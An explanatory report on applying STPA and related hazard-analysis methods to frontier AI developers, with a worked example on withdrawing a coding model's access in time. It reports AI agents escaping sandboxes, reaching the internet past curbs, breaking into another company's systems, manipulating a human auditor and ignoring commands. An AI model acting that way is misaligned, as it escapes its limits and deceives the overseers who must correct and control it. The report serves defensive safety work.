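# Sociotechnical hazard analysis and the governance of frontier AI

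## What is sociotechnical hazard analysis, and what governs frontier AI today?

Sociotechnical hazard analysis is a family of safety-engineering methods for working out in advance how a system could cause harm. Safety engineers have traditionally looked for parts that might break, but these methods also cover harm that arises from interactions among people, organisations and machines, sometimes when nothing has broken. The best known method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), comes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and engineers use it mainly in aviation, defence and the car industry. Since 2025, a few researchers have tried STPA and some related methods on the companies that develop frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day and the systems built on them). They propose that developers adopt such methods alongside the safety policies, tests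 and laws that already apply to them.

### Loss, hazard and risk

In their introductory STPA handbook for engineers, Leveson and Thomas (2018) define a loss as any outcome that a system's stakeholders find unacceptable, such as a death, a polluted river, a leaked secret or a failed space mission. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions outside the system are at their worst.

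When a driver follows a lorry down the motorway with a gap of ten metres, the short gap is the hazard. On most days it causes no harm, because the lorry keeps a steady speed. The loss is a crash in which somebody gets hurt, and it requires both the short gap and a lorry that brakes hard. The driver can't control the lorry's brakes but can control the gap, which is why engineers focus on hazards. Reversing the hazard gives a safety constraint, a condition that must hold for the hazard not to arise. Here, the constraint is that the car must keep a gap long enough to stop in.

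ISO/IEC Guide 51, the basis for many international product-safety standards, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) applies that definition to AI. For the driver, the risk is the chance of a crash on that journey combined with how bad the injuries would be.

Writers on AI define "hazard" in different ways. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how to argue that a frontier model is safe, uses the broader definition common in risk management, a potential source of harm. Under that definition, a model's ability to help with a biological weapon is a hazard. In STPA, the ability alone would not be a hazard, just as an aircraft in flight is not one, although it could crash. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues,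 2026) gives an example closer to an STPA hazard in its list for a typical developer, which includes safeguards that do not match the actual abilities of the model in use. The definition affects whether analysts look for hazards in the model or in the arrangements around it.

### Methods that look for failures

Most safety-engineering tools are 50 to 70 years old, according to Leveson's *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026). Several of them come up often in discussions of AI. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts examine each part of a system to work out how it could fail and what would follow. A fault tree traces a single unwanted event back to its causes, with AND and OR gates that show which combinations of failures would be enough to cause it. A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is a structured team brainstorm that dates from the 1960s, as *Hazard Management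 in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) notes. Specialists go through a design and consider departures from what the designers intended, such as no flow in a pipe that should have some.

A bow-tie diagram has a critical event at its centre, causes on the left, consequences on the right, and barriers on both sides. In Touzet and colleagues' AI example, the critical event is a human losing control of a powerful AI agent. Red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, is a barrier on the left, and an internationally coordinated shutdown is one on the right.

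Leveson argues that the traditional tools all assume an accident begins when a part fails, a person makes an error, or operating conditions deviate in a way that makes a part fail. The accident is then a chain of events. For example, moisture gets into a tank, the metal corrodes and weakens, and at a certain pressure the tank bursts. This view leads people to try to prevent accidents by making parts more reliable or by putting barriers between links in the chain. In Leveson's account, this approach worked well enough for electromechanical machinery but works less well for software, which does not wear out. Software mostly contributes to accidents by doing exactly what its developers intended in a situation where that behaviour is unsafe.

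This description comes from Leveson, who developed the rival theory, and it fits some of the older methods better than others. It fits FMEA closely, but HAZOP, as Leveson acknowledges, covers deviations as well as failures. Analysts can also use the older tools more loosely than the textbooks suggest. For example, Touzet and colleagues sketch a fault tree for an AI disinformation campaign in which one branch is a recommendation algorithm that amplifies the content while working as intended. They list STPA alongside the older methods as another way to build scenarios.

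Carlucci and colleagues were stricter and set aside fault trees, bow ties, HAZOP and FMEA for a study of how a developer might lose control of its own AI agents. They did so partly because fault trees and bow ties assume a clear triggering event, whereas a developer may lose control gradually.

### Safety as a control problem

Leveson's alternative is a theory of accidents called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). According to STAMP, accidents happen because nothing kept the system's behaviour within its safety constraints. The theory's basic unit is a loop in which a controller gives commands, called control actions, to a process and receives feedback from it. The controller may be a person, a team, a program or an AI model. It uses the feedback to form a belief about the state of the process, called the process model, and acts on that belief. The driver behind the lorry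 is a controller. In fog, the driver may believe that the gap is fifty metres when it is ten, and drive in a way that would be sensible at fifty. This can happen even when the brakes, the engine and the driver's reflexes are all in perfect order.

One of Leveson's examples is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Staff were restarting the plant after maintenance, and the procedure included warming the reactors with ethylbenzene, a liquid that everyone believed could not react with the catalyst pellets inside. It did react, and gave off gas. Meanwhile, the liquid in a separation vessel rose above its limit. To keep liquid out of the flare, where the plant discharges its waste gas, an automatic system closed the way to it, which also trapped the gas. The pressure rose faster than the relief devices could release it, and the reactor exploded. The protective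 devices had worked as designed, and no part had failed before the reactor did.

STAMP also defines risk in its own way, as how well the controls can enforce the safety constraints, without reference to probability or severity. A STAMP analysis can therefore show where control is weak, but it doesn't estimate how likely an accident is. Touzet and colleagues sketch a regime in which regulators compare estimated risks with limits fixed in advance, and they would have to get that estimate by other means.

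Engineers apply the theory through several methods. They use STPA to anticipate problems, starting from losses and hazards, mapping who controls what, and looking for commands that could be unsafe and reasons a controller might give them. They use CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) to investigate accidents and incidents. STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis) is for checking a written description of how people mean to run a system for gaps, such as a task that nobody owns. FRAM (the Functional Resonance Analysis Method) comes from a different line of work, by the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel. Analysts use it to study how normal variations in everyday work can combine to cause harm even though no single step went wrong.

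### What "sociotechnical" adds

The operators at Moerdijk increased the heat when the reactor was already too hot, but they were not solely responsible for the explosion. They had no training in starting up the plant, and the automatic control system gave them almost no help with it. Operators without the necessary experience had written the work instructions, and no safety engineer had reviewed them. Earlier tests had shown the catalyst to be harmless with ethylbenzene, but its composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests. Government inspectors, short of resources, mainly checked that the company had the right documents.

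A sociotechnical analysis includes all of these people in the system it studies. Managers and regulators are controllers too, who give commands, rely on feedback and may hold outdated beliefs. Leveson and Thomas also count culture, insurance, the courts and staff incentives among the means of control. An essay on AI risk management from Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute applies similar reasoning. Its central claim is that human, technical and social components produce harm together, so making one component less dangerous may do little to reduce the harm.

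The analyst chooses how much of society to include inside the boundary. Carlucci and colleagues draw it around the developer. Inside are the engineers who give an AI coding agent its tasks, the reviewers who accept its code, the systems that monitor the agent and the policies that apply to all of them. They leave wider society outside, as a stakeholder at a higher level, because they judged that mixing the two levels would make the analysis too diffuse to produce actionable requirements. The Knight essay favours a wider view and recommends that policymakers begin by mapping the technology and organisations connected with one particular harm, and that they bring in experts from outside the companies.

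### What governs frontier AI now

Companies' own policies are central to how frontier AI is governed today. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which severe risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a set level of ability, called a capability threshold. The first appeared in September 2023, and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, counts twelve companies with such a policy by December 2025. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has thresholds named High and Critical. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For a model that reaches Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership accepts or rejects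 them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

These policies are still changing. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported early evidence that a coming model might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and began rewriting its safety rules.

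Model evaluations test whether a model has reached a threshold. Developers test, for instance, whether a model could carry out a cyber-attack or do AI research on its own, and increasingly whether it deceives the people in charge of it. Touzet and colleagues point out that most public estimates of AI risk stop at evaluation scores. They argue that a score is only one input to a risk estimate, because the harm also depends on who uses the model, against what target and by what route.

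A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Other safety-critical industries have long relied on safety cases, but AI developers are only starting to. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that structured safety documentation should be a requirement before any further frontier reinforcement learning run, and described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify the practice. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safeguards at each stage: sandboxed environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring while its own staff use a model, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release.

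Third-party audits, in which outsiders check a company's safety work, are less settled. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* credits Anthropic with commitments to such audits, but finds that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lack genuinely independent audits, numerical thresholds and clear authority to decide. The rules for auditors are also still taking shape. In 2026 OpenAI supported two California bills, one on the infrastructure for independent safety assessments and the other on standards for AI auditors.

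Some of these voluntary practices are starting to become legal requirements. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, and the European Union's AI Act has a code of practice under which developers assess and reduce large-scale risks. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit both. The company has said it wants Congress to set mandatory national requirements.

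Incident reporting covers what has already gone wrong. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a safety incident, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent. OpenAI added a voluntary scheme in September 2026. Any employee can flag a case, and the company aims to publish within six business days if the case is ready for disclosure, or within twelve if it needs a minor investigation, according to Asianet Newsable in *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. An unauthorised action or an attempt to evade oversight qualifies even if it caused no harm, Hürriyet Daily News reported in *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*.

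### Where the list of risks comes from

Safety frameworks mostly work by if-then rules, under which a company takes certain precautions if a model can do a certain dangerous thing. These rules direct effort to a few threats that could do enormous damage, and Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, accepts that work on those threats should come first. But someone has to decide which dangers the rules cover. Mylius found that the companies' frameworks mention expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasting exercises, but describe no systematic method for finding hazards.

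The Knight essay goes further, arguing that good governance would start with the harm, whereas current practice starts with a hazard, usually something a model can do, and then works out how harm might follow. STPA also starts with harm, working back from losses to the states and commands that could cause them.

Safety cases face the same difficulty. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* treats hazard identification as the foundation of any safety case, and adds that it is currently unclear which hazardous events frontier AI developers should identify. Even good evidence can only support claims about the hazards that someone thought to include.

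Mylius worked from published documents, and several companies have revised theirs since. A company may also have a thorough method that it does not describe in public. In that case its own staff may be able to judge whether the list is complete, but outsiders who have only the published framework cannot.

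## How is a hazard analysis done, step by step?

STPA has four steps. Analysts first define the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, a diagram of who gives commands to whom and what information comes back. Next, they examine how each command could lead to a hazard. Finally, they work out what could cause those unsafe commands. In their handbook, Leveson and Thomas teach the steps using the example of an airliner's wheel brakes.

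A hypothetical example shows how the same steps apply to an AI developer. A company has trained a new coding model and wants its engineers to start using it now, although the testing team needs another three weeks to finish. The model will be able to read and change the company's code. The main safeguards are an automatic monitor that watches each session and a sandbox that limits what the model can reach, but staff set both up for the previous model. Real developers have a similar stage. At OpenAI, for example, a model must pass a safety review before employees use it for practical work.

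### Step one: losses, hazards and constraints

Analysts begin by listing the stakeholders and what each of them values, then define losses from those values. The owners of the constructed company value their confidential code, so one loss (L1) is that outsiders obtain it. The engineers need to know what their own systems are doing, so a second loss (L2) is that the company loses control of its code or computers. Other organisations are stakeholders too because the model might damage their systems, which is the third loss (L3). Leveson and Thomas advise against naming causes at this stage. "The monitor fails and code leaks" would be a poor entry because it would focus the analysts on the monitor and draw their attention away from other ways code could leak.

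The next step is to list the hazards. Each must be a state that the designers can control and never want, like the short gap behind the lorry. The handbook suggests listing no more than about seven to ten and warns against using the word "unsafe" in any of them. A hazard worded as "The model is in an unsafe state" does not specify what would make it unsafe.

The constructed company would have several hazards. One (H1) is that the safeguards do not match the model's actual capabilities. Carlucci and colleagues include this hazard in their list for a typical developer. It could lead to any of the three losses. On most days it would do no harm, because engineers would ask for ordinary code and get it. In the worst case, the model would do something the monitor was not set up to detect.

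The first constraint reverses the hazard by requiring the safeguards to match what the model can do for as long as anyone is using it. The second applies if the first is broken and the model turns out to be more capable than the safeguards allow for. The company must then detect the mismatch, and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model to what they can cover. Carlucci and colleagues derive both constraints from the same hazard. Neither constraint includes a method for meeting it, because choosing a solution early can lead engineers to overlook a better one.

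### Step two: the control structure

In the diagram, controllers with more authority go higher up. Downward arrows are commands and upward arrows are feedback. An arrow from a committee to the staff means only that the committee can give the staff orders. Analysts don't assume that the orders will be right or that the staff will obey them. They start with a coarse diagram, in which a whole team may be a single box, and add detail where they need it.

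In the constructed company, a release committee decides who may use the model, a monitoring team looks after the monitor, and a duty engineer responds to alerts. The engineers who use the model give it tasks. The model is also a controller, because it gives commands that change the code. The four commands that matter most for H1 are granting access, withdrawing access, updating the monitoring and halting a session.

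Leveson and Thomas work out what feedback a controller needs by reasoning back from its job. For example, an airliner's brake computer has to pulse the brakes in a skid, so it must be able to detect a skid, and for that it needs readings of wheel speed. The same reasoning gives the following for the AI company.

| Controller | Command | What the controller has to know | Feedback that would supply it |
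|---|---|---|---|
| Release committee | Grant access | What the model can do, and what the safeguards can catch | Test results so far, and a list of unfinished tests |
| Release committee (assumed) | Withdraw access | Whether the model has turned out to be more capable than expected | New test results, and reports of serious alerts |
| Monitoring team | Update monitoring | Which version is in use, and what the monitor misses | Notice of each new version, test results, and trial attacks on the monitor |
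| Duty engineer | Halt a session | What the session is doing now | Alerts and a live record of the session |

Just drawing the diagram can expose faults, and here it exposes two. First, the testing team sends its results to the release committee but not to the monitoring team, which therefore has no reliable way to learn what the new model can do. Second, the company's policy lets the committee grant early access, but nobody has written down who may withdraw it, which is why the word "assumed" appears in the table. Carlucci and colleagues found the same imbalance in what real developers publish.

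### Step three: sixteen questions

A control action can be unsafe in four ways:

1. Nobody gives the command, and its absence leads to a hazard.
2. Somebody gives the command, and it leads to a hazard.
3. Somebody gives a command that could have been safe, but too early, too late or in the wrong order.
4. The command stops too soon or goes on too long. This applies only to commands that last for some time, such as pressing a brake.

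The handbook calls these four categories "provably complete". The reasoning is that either someone gives a command or nobody does, and if someone does, the fault can lie in the command itself, in when it starts or in when it ends. A command with the wrong content, such as braking too gently or on one side only, belongs to the second category.

An STPA table makes the search systematic by giving every command a cell for each of the four ways it could be unsafe. If the analysts skip one, the cell is empty and a reviewer can ask why. Experts at a workshop, by contrast, tend to think of dangers like those they have met before, and nobody can tell from their list what they forgot to consider. The table covers only the kinds of fault, however, so analysts still have to think of the circumstances in which each fault would matter.

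Four commands and four ways give sixteen questions about H1.

| Command | Nobody gives it | Somebody gives it | Wrong time or order | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant access | Could withholding the model leave the company with safeguards that don't fit it? | Could the committee release a model that the safeguards don't fit? | Could staff get access before the monitoring team has updated the monitor? | Could a short trial run on after the model has changed? |
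| Withdraw access | Could staff keep access after tests reveal a dangerous ability? | Could withdrawal itself weaken the safeguards? | Could withdrawal come after the harm? | Could access return before anyone has fixed the safeguards? |
| Update monitoring | Could the monitor keep its old settings? | Could an update make the monitor miss more? | Could the update come after staff have started work? | Could the team end a period of extra monitoring too soon? |
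| Halt a session | Could a dangerous session carry on? | Could a halt leave a security change half finished? | Could the halt come after the damage? | Does a halt last for any length of time? |

When the answer is yes, the analysts write it down as an unsafe control action with five parts: the controller, the type of fault, the command, the context and the hazard. One example is "the release committee grants access to staff while the monitor still has the previous model's settings [H1]". The analysts must state the context because engineers would never include a command that was unsafe in every situation. An airliner's brakes are vital after landing but dangerous during take-off. The context must also describe the actual conditions. "The committee grants access because it wrongly believes the monitor is ready" mixes the unsafe command with one of its causes, and causes belong in step four.

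Some of the answers are less obvious. Withholding access can be unsafe, even though a model that nobody uses can't do anything that the safeguards miss. The monitoring team needs the model to find settings that suit it, and if the committee withholds it from everybody until launch day, the team first tries it on the same day as all the other staff. Withdrawing access can also be unsafe if it cuts off the monitoring team halfway through a repair. An update to the monitor could make things worse too. After a week of false alarms, the team might raise the monitor's alert threshold, and the new model's attempts to get into the network might then fall just below it.

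The answer to the last question in the table depends on how the company built its halt command. If a halt ends a session permanently, the command has no duration and the analysts mark the cell "not applicable". If a halt only freezes the session, somebody could unfreeze it too soon, which would be another unsafe control action.

The committee might also withdraw access when nothing is wrong, and the engineers would lose days of work. This harm matches neither H1 nor any of the three losses. Leveson and Thomas say that an important answer that fits no hazard may mean a hazard is missing, so the analysts would return to step one and revise their lists. Mylius counted lost research productivity among the losses in his analysis of an AI company.

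Analysts keep late withdrawal of access on the list even though the duty engineer can halt any dangerous session. STPA is a worst-case method, and in the worst case the engineer is asleep or looking at a different session. Even with a good backup, the company would still want to withdraw access on time.

### Step four: why withdrawal might come too late

Suppose the analysts have written, "The release committee withdraws access too late, after tests have shown that the model can break into systems that the monitor does not watch [H1]." They next build two kinds of loss scenarios. In the first, the controller gives an unsafe command or fails to give a needed one. In the second, the controller gives the right command but it does not take effect.

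For the first kind, the handbook lists four possible causes: a physical failure of the controller, a flawed way of deciding, an unsafe instruction from another controller, and a false belief about the situation. If the belief is false, the analysts also examine the feedback that led to it. In one of the handbook's scenarios, an aircraft has just landed and is still rolling. The wheel-speed signal can briefly drop to zero while the anti-skid system is operating. The brake computer then treats the aircraft as stationary and does not brake, even though no component has failed.

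The hypothetical company's decision process could be too slow. Suppose withdrawal requires a written report and a vote by a committee that meets on Thursdays. If a result arrived on a Friday, the committee wouldn't vote for six days, even if every member would have voted for withdrawal immediately.

The feedback could also go missing if the testers put the result in the file for the public launch, which the committee won't open for another three weeks. The committee's belief about the model may also be out of date. The members approved the new model because early tests found it much like the old one, but the developers have since replaced it with a further-trained version under the same name. Even if the new result reaches the members, they may think it matters only for the launch and not for the staff already using the model.

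Authority is also missing. The duty engineer sees the alerts but thinks only the committee can withdraw access, while the committee's chair thinks the duty engineer handles emergencies, so each waits for the other.

In the second kind of scenario, the committee correctly gives the order on time, but the company's systems check permission only when somebody logs in. Sessions that are already open therefore keep running overnight.

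According to Leveson and Thomas, the most common mistake in this step is to list single causes, such as "slow procedure" and "missing feedback", without joining them into a scenario. For example, a scenario might begin on Friday afternoon, when a tester finds that the model can break into parts of the network and files the result for the launch. That night, a session starts breaking in. The duty engineer gets an alert about odd network traffic but doesn't know about the test result, assumes the model is the version the committee approved, and leaves a note for Thursday's meeting. Sending the result to the committee would not have been enough, because the committee could not meet in time. Giving the duty engineer authority to act might not have been enough either, because without the result the engineer might still have left the session alone. The company therefore needs to fix both the slow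 procedure and the missing feedback.

### How late is too late?

The company has to be able to say what "too late" means. It acts in time only if

**time to detect + time to decide + time to carry out < time to harm**

The time to harm runs from when a session begins the dangerous activity to when the loss can no longer be prevented. In the handbook's examples the time limit is often blank, as in braking "within TBD seconds" of touchdown. Engineers have to supply the number, and the inequality is one way to work it out.

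Suppose a session needs four hours to find the confidential code and copy it to an outside computer. The alert reaches the duty engineer after 30 minutes. The committee then takes five hours to arrange an emergency meeting and reach a decision, and cutting off access takes another 35 seconds.

30 min + 5 h + 35 s = 5 h 30 min 35 s, which is more than 4 h

The company is an hour and a half too late. An instant switch would save only 35 seconds, and even with an instant alert as well, the company would miss the limit by an hour because it takes too long to decide. The decision would be faster if the duty engineer could suspend access and had 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm.

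30 min + 30 min + 35 s = 1 h 0 min 35 s, which is less than 4 h

The company now has almost three hours to spare.

The figures in the second sum come from OpenAI. In August 2026 OpenAI said it aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system picking up concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, its teams then have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false, and if they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system that can stop any research job from getting further output from a model. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that Control Room does this within 35 seconds of receiving the instruction. On these figures, carrying out the order to stop takes about 1% of the total time. The figures are for monitoring and stopping research work, not for withdrawing access from staff. The first 30 minutes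 is also a target, and it leaves out any time before the monitoring system detects something.

Deciding can take much longer in practice. In September 2026 a model in training at OpenAI found a way onto the live internet. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. But the run continued for about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The run had not stopped automatically as expected, and there was confusion about whether it should have. Control Room came later and should make a stop order faster to carry out, but somebody or something still has to decide to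 give the order.

The time to harm varies a great deal. OpenAI also replayed the records of an incident in July, in which its agents escaped from their sandbox and later broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Business Today reported that, in the replay, the new monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. Even with its five-hour meeting, the constructed company's committee would have been fast enough to act before the break-in. But if a model could cause harm in 45 minutes, even the duty engineer would be too slow. The company would then have to detect the activity sooner, suspend access automatically before anyone reviewed the alert, or give the model less access so that harm would take longer.

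STPA is a worst-case method, so the analyst should use the times for the slowest plausible response and the fastest plausible harm. An average alert time of ten minutes is little help if alerts on a Sunday night take six hours to reach anyone.

### From scenarios to requirements

Analysts can reverse an unsafe control action to get a constraint, as they do with a hazard. In this example, the company must withdraw access before a mismatch between the model and its safeguards can cause a loss. The loss scenarios make this constraint more specific, because each cause leads to a requirement. The company then gives each requirement an owner and a test.

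| Cause of late withdrawal | Requirement | Owner | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow procedure | Within 30 minutes of a serious alert or test result, the duty engineer rules out a false alarm or suspends access. The committee reviews the decision afterwards. | Chair of the release committee | Send a realistic practice alert on a weekend night and time the response |
| Missing feedback | Any serious alert, or any test result that shows a dangerous new ability, reaches the duty engineer and the monitoring team within 30 minutes. | Head of testing for results, head of monitoring for alerts | Plant a dummy result and a dummy alert, and time their arrival |
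| Outdated belief about the model | Permission to use the model covers one version only and lapses when the version changes. | Head of model development | Change the version in a trial system and check that access lapses |
| No one with the authority | Every shift has a named person, and a deputy, who may withdraw access. | Chief executive | At random hours, ask staff who that person is, then phone the person |
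| Order not carried out | Withdrawing access ends all running sessions within one minute. | Head of infrastructure | Start a long session, withdraw access and look for further output |

The three time limits in the table add up to 61 minutes, well inside the four hours the company assumed. If a later model could do the same harm in 50 minutes, the limits would be too long, and the company would know which figures to change and who was responsible for them.

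Every entry in an STPA analysis links to the entry it came from, which engineers call traceability. For example, the weekend practice alert tests the requirement that the duty engineer can act without waiting for the committee. That requirement exists because a slow procedure could delay the withdrawal of access. Late withdrawal is an unsafe control action because it leaves staff using a model that the safeguards do not fit (H1). H1 could lead to the theft of the company's code (L1), a loss of control over its own systems (L2) or damage to someone else's systems (L3). The links need not be one to one, and a single requirement may help to prevent several losses.

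A manager who wants to drop the unpopular weekend tests can use the links to see which losses the tests help to prevent. An auditor can start with a loss, such as damage to other organisations, and check whether any tested requirement leads back to it. When the company replaces the model or reorganises a team, the analysts can follow the links to find which entries they need to redo.

The finished analysis identifies several ways the company could withdraw access too late, but it doesn't estimate how likely each one is. It also doesn't prove that the analysts missed nothing. Carlucci and colleagues point out that different analysts would plausibly draw different diagrams, and the four ways a command can be unsafe are checked only for commands in the diagram. If engineers in the example company lend their logins to colleagues in other teams, they are also granting access, but none of the sixteen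 questions covers this.

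## What has it found when applied to frontier AI developers?

Outside researchers have applied these methods to frontier AI developers using only published documents. The problems they describe mostly concern people and organisations. Staff may see a danger but lack the power to order a shutdown. Some important jobs have no publicly named owner, alerts can arrive after the work is finished, and safeguards can weaken through a series of reasonable decisions. Only a company's own staff could confirm whether it has these problems.

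### From proposal to guideline

Dobbe (2022) made an early case for using STPA on AI in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, which applied to AI seven lessons that Leveson had drawn from accidents involving software. One lesson is that an operator's error is a product of the operator's working environment. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the test driver was looking at a phone. US investigators gave the driver's conduct as the probable cause, but they also criticised Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and too little protection against complacency. Dobbe argued that a safety analysis of an AI system has to include the operator's working environment as well as the model.

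In 2023 the safety researcher Heidy Khlaaf proposed STPA for studying behaviour that emerges when complex subsystems interact. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, were more cautious. They reviewed ten techniques for companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence, and gave STPA the lowest of their three grades, "encouraged". They thought STPA could help a company check whether it was ready to control an unusually powerful model. But it takes a long time to learn and apply, and experts still disagreed about whether it was more useful than older techniques. They advised companies to start with bow-tie diagrams and use STPA for the more complex issues. In March 2025, *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, a response to the International AI Safety Report, argued again that AI safety could learn from system safety.

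By then Rismani, Dobbe and Moon had tried STPA on three real AI systems that use different kinds of machine learning (*From Silos to Systems*, 2024). The first is a Dutch system that uses linear regression to warn doctors that a premature baby may be developing sepsis. The second, from a Canadian project, uses reinforcement learning to set insulin doses for people with diabetes. The third case was image generators, which some artists use to make storyboards for videos. Rismani met the sepsis developers once and worked mainly from their published paper. The insulin study involved monthly meetings with two researchers for eight months, and the image generator study involved eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people.

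The team drew three control diagrams for each system. They found that the four steps of STPA still worked but needed some changes, which they collected in a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). One change is to consider a wider range of losses, which for the image generators included loss of creativity, loss of diversity and damage to reputations.

PHASE also lets the same AI system have different roles in different places. The sepsis warning is information for doctors to consider if they may ignore it, but if the hospital requires them to follow it, the warning system is in effect a controller and the doctors carry out its commands. The control diagram has to show which arrangement applies, because a false alarm matters more when nobody may overrule it.

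Another change deals with models that evolve after the first analysis. Developers may retrain a model, or users may find new purposes for it, before anyone adapts the safeguards. Rismani and colleagues say analysts using traditional STPA do not usually consider this, because the systems they study have fixed capabilities.

In all three cases, the team found that feedback between groups of developers was missing. People who build a model often use data that another group collected earlier, and have no regular way to tell that group about problems. The team also describe a hazard that testing the model alone would miss. The sepsis model might pass an accuracy test, but a doctor who misunderstood its alarm could still make the wrong diagnosis.

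Rismani and colleagues did not apply another method to the same systems, so it is unclear how many of these problems a different method would have found. None of their cases involved a frontier developer or an agent like the ones that now write code inside those companies.

### Pressure not to shut down

Mylius applied STPA to such an agent in 2025. The starting point was a sketch of a safety case that Korbak and colleagues had published earlier that year. In their scenario, an AI agent runs experiments on confidential code inside a developer, and the company does not know whether it can trust the agent. The sketch comes from a field called AI control, in which researchers design safeguards that should work even if a model is trying to cause harm. (STPA uses the word "control" more broadly.)

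Mylius considered only the theft of code by the agent, and only the period after the company had deployed the agent. Mylius followed one of the 18 hazards, the agent sending confidential data to someone outside, through all four steps. Mylius then chose four unsafe control actions to illustrate different kinds of cause, and developed a loss scenario for each.

In one scenario, the team that runs the safeguards detects an attempt to steal code but puts off shutting down the agent, because the company wants to finish an important piece of research. Mylius lists several causes that combine to produce the delay:

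- The security staff have no authority to enforce a shutdown if the research leaders resist.
- The company's goal of fast research conflicts with its security rules.
- The team believes, wrongly, that closer monitoring will be enough while the agent finishes its task.
- The people making the decision underestimate the damage that a theft would do.

In this scenario, the company loses its code even though the detection system works, so a better detector would not help. The company would need to give someone the authority to stop the agent and prevent research leaders from overruling that person.

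In another scenario, the agent persuades the human auditor who checks suspicious work to trust work that the auditor would otherwise have rejected. The causes again include the way the company organises the job. Nobody checks the auditor's decision, and because auditors do not rotate, the agent has time to build a relationship with one of them.

Mylius acknowledges that Korbak and colleagues did not intend their sketch to be exhaustive, so its omissions do not show that they overlooked these causes. A team preparing a full safety case might have identified the causes without STPA, and Mylius accepts that another systematic method might have produced similar results. Mylius also proposed ways to connect STPA to developers' existing safety processes.

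### Prompts for thinking about loss of control

In STPA's last step, analysts think of reasons a controller might act unsafely, and people new to AI may not know where to look. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) offers prompts to help them. The prompts cover each part of a simple control loop in which people oversee an AI system in operation.

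| Part of the loop | Examples of causes to consider |
|---|---|
| How the people in charge decide | Regulation lags behind the technology. The organisation depends on the AI too much to switch it off. It relaxes its safeguards after a period without accidents. The AI acts faster than people can respond. |
| What they believe about the AI | They misunderstand its goals. They think it is more or less capable than it is. They do not notice that its behaviour has changed in new conditions. |
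| How the AI responds | It ignores a command because it has different goals, or because it judges that obeying would be dangerous. |
| Commands and feedback | A command arrives late or not at all. Information about the AI is missing or wrong. |

Several of these causes don't involve a fault in the model. For example, a company might go a year without accidents by luck and decide that its safeguards were unnecessary.

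The team tried the prompts on an invented case in which an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to read suspects' chats and flag bomb plots. The prompts led them to scenarios such as one in which officials check samples of the agent's work, miscalculate its error rate and adjust the agent in the wrong direction. They found the prompts straightforward to use, and many applied to the case. But they had written both the prompts and the case, so the exercise doesn't show how useful the prompts would be to other analysts.

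Barrett and colleagues' prompts exclude groups of AI agents, AI that improves itself or changes its own training, systems with no single controller, and controllers that combine people and AI. They also leave out anyone who deliberately undermines the controls, and the managers and regulators above the people in charge, except where they set the safety rules. Some of these exclusions matter for frontier developers today. For instance, Carlucci and colleagues report that Anthropic has run research agents in parallel that share code and findings.

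### Jobs without a named owner

Carlucci and colleagues published the broadest of these studies in June 2026. They applied STECA, STPA and FRAM to a generic developer that uses an AI agent to write code. They based this developer on documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, on the law and on research on AI control. It has substantial safeguards, including sandboxes, automatic monitoring, human review of code and an incident response process. The researchers examined how the developer could still lose the ability to check, reverse or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

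They used STECA to look for gaps in the company's plan for running the system. The method, which comes from a 2015 MIT thesis by Fleming, starts with a document called a concept of operations. Engineers normally write one early in a project to describe who will be in charge, what orders they can give and what information they will receive. Analysts turn the description into a list of control loops and then make three checks:

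1. Is each loop complete? It needs a controller, a control action, something to control and feedback.
2. Has somebody taken responsibility for each safety constraint?
3. Do controllers who affect the same process coordinate with one another?

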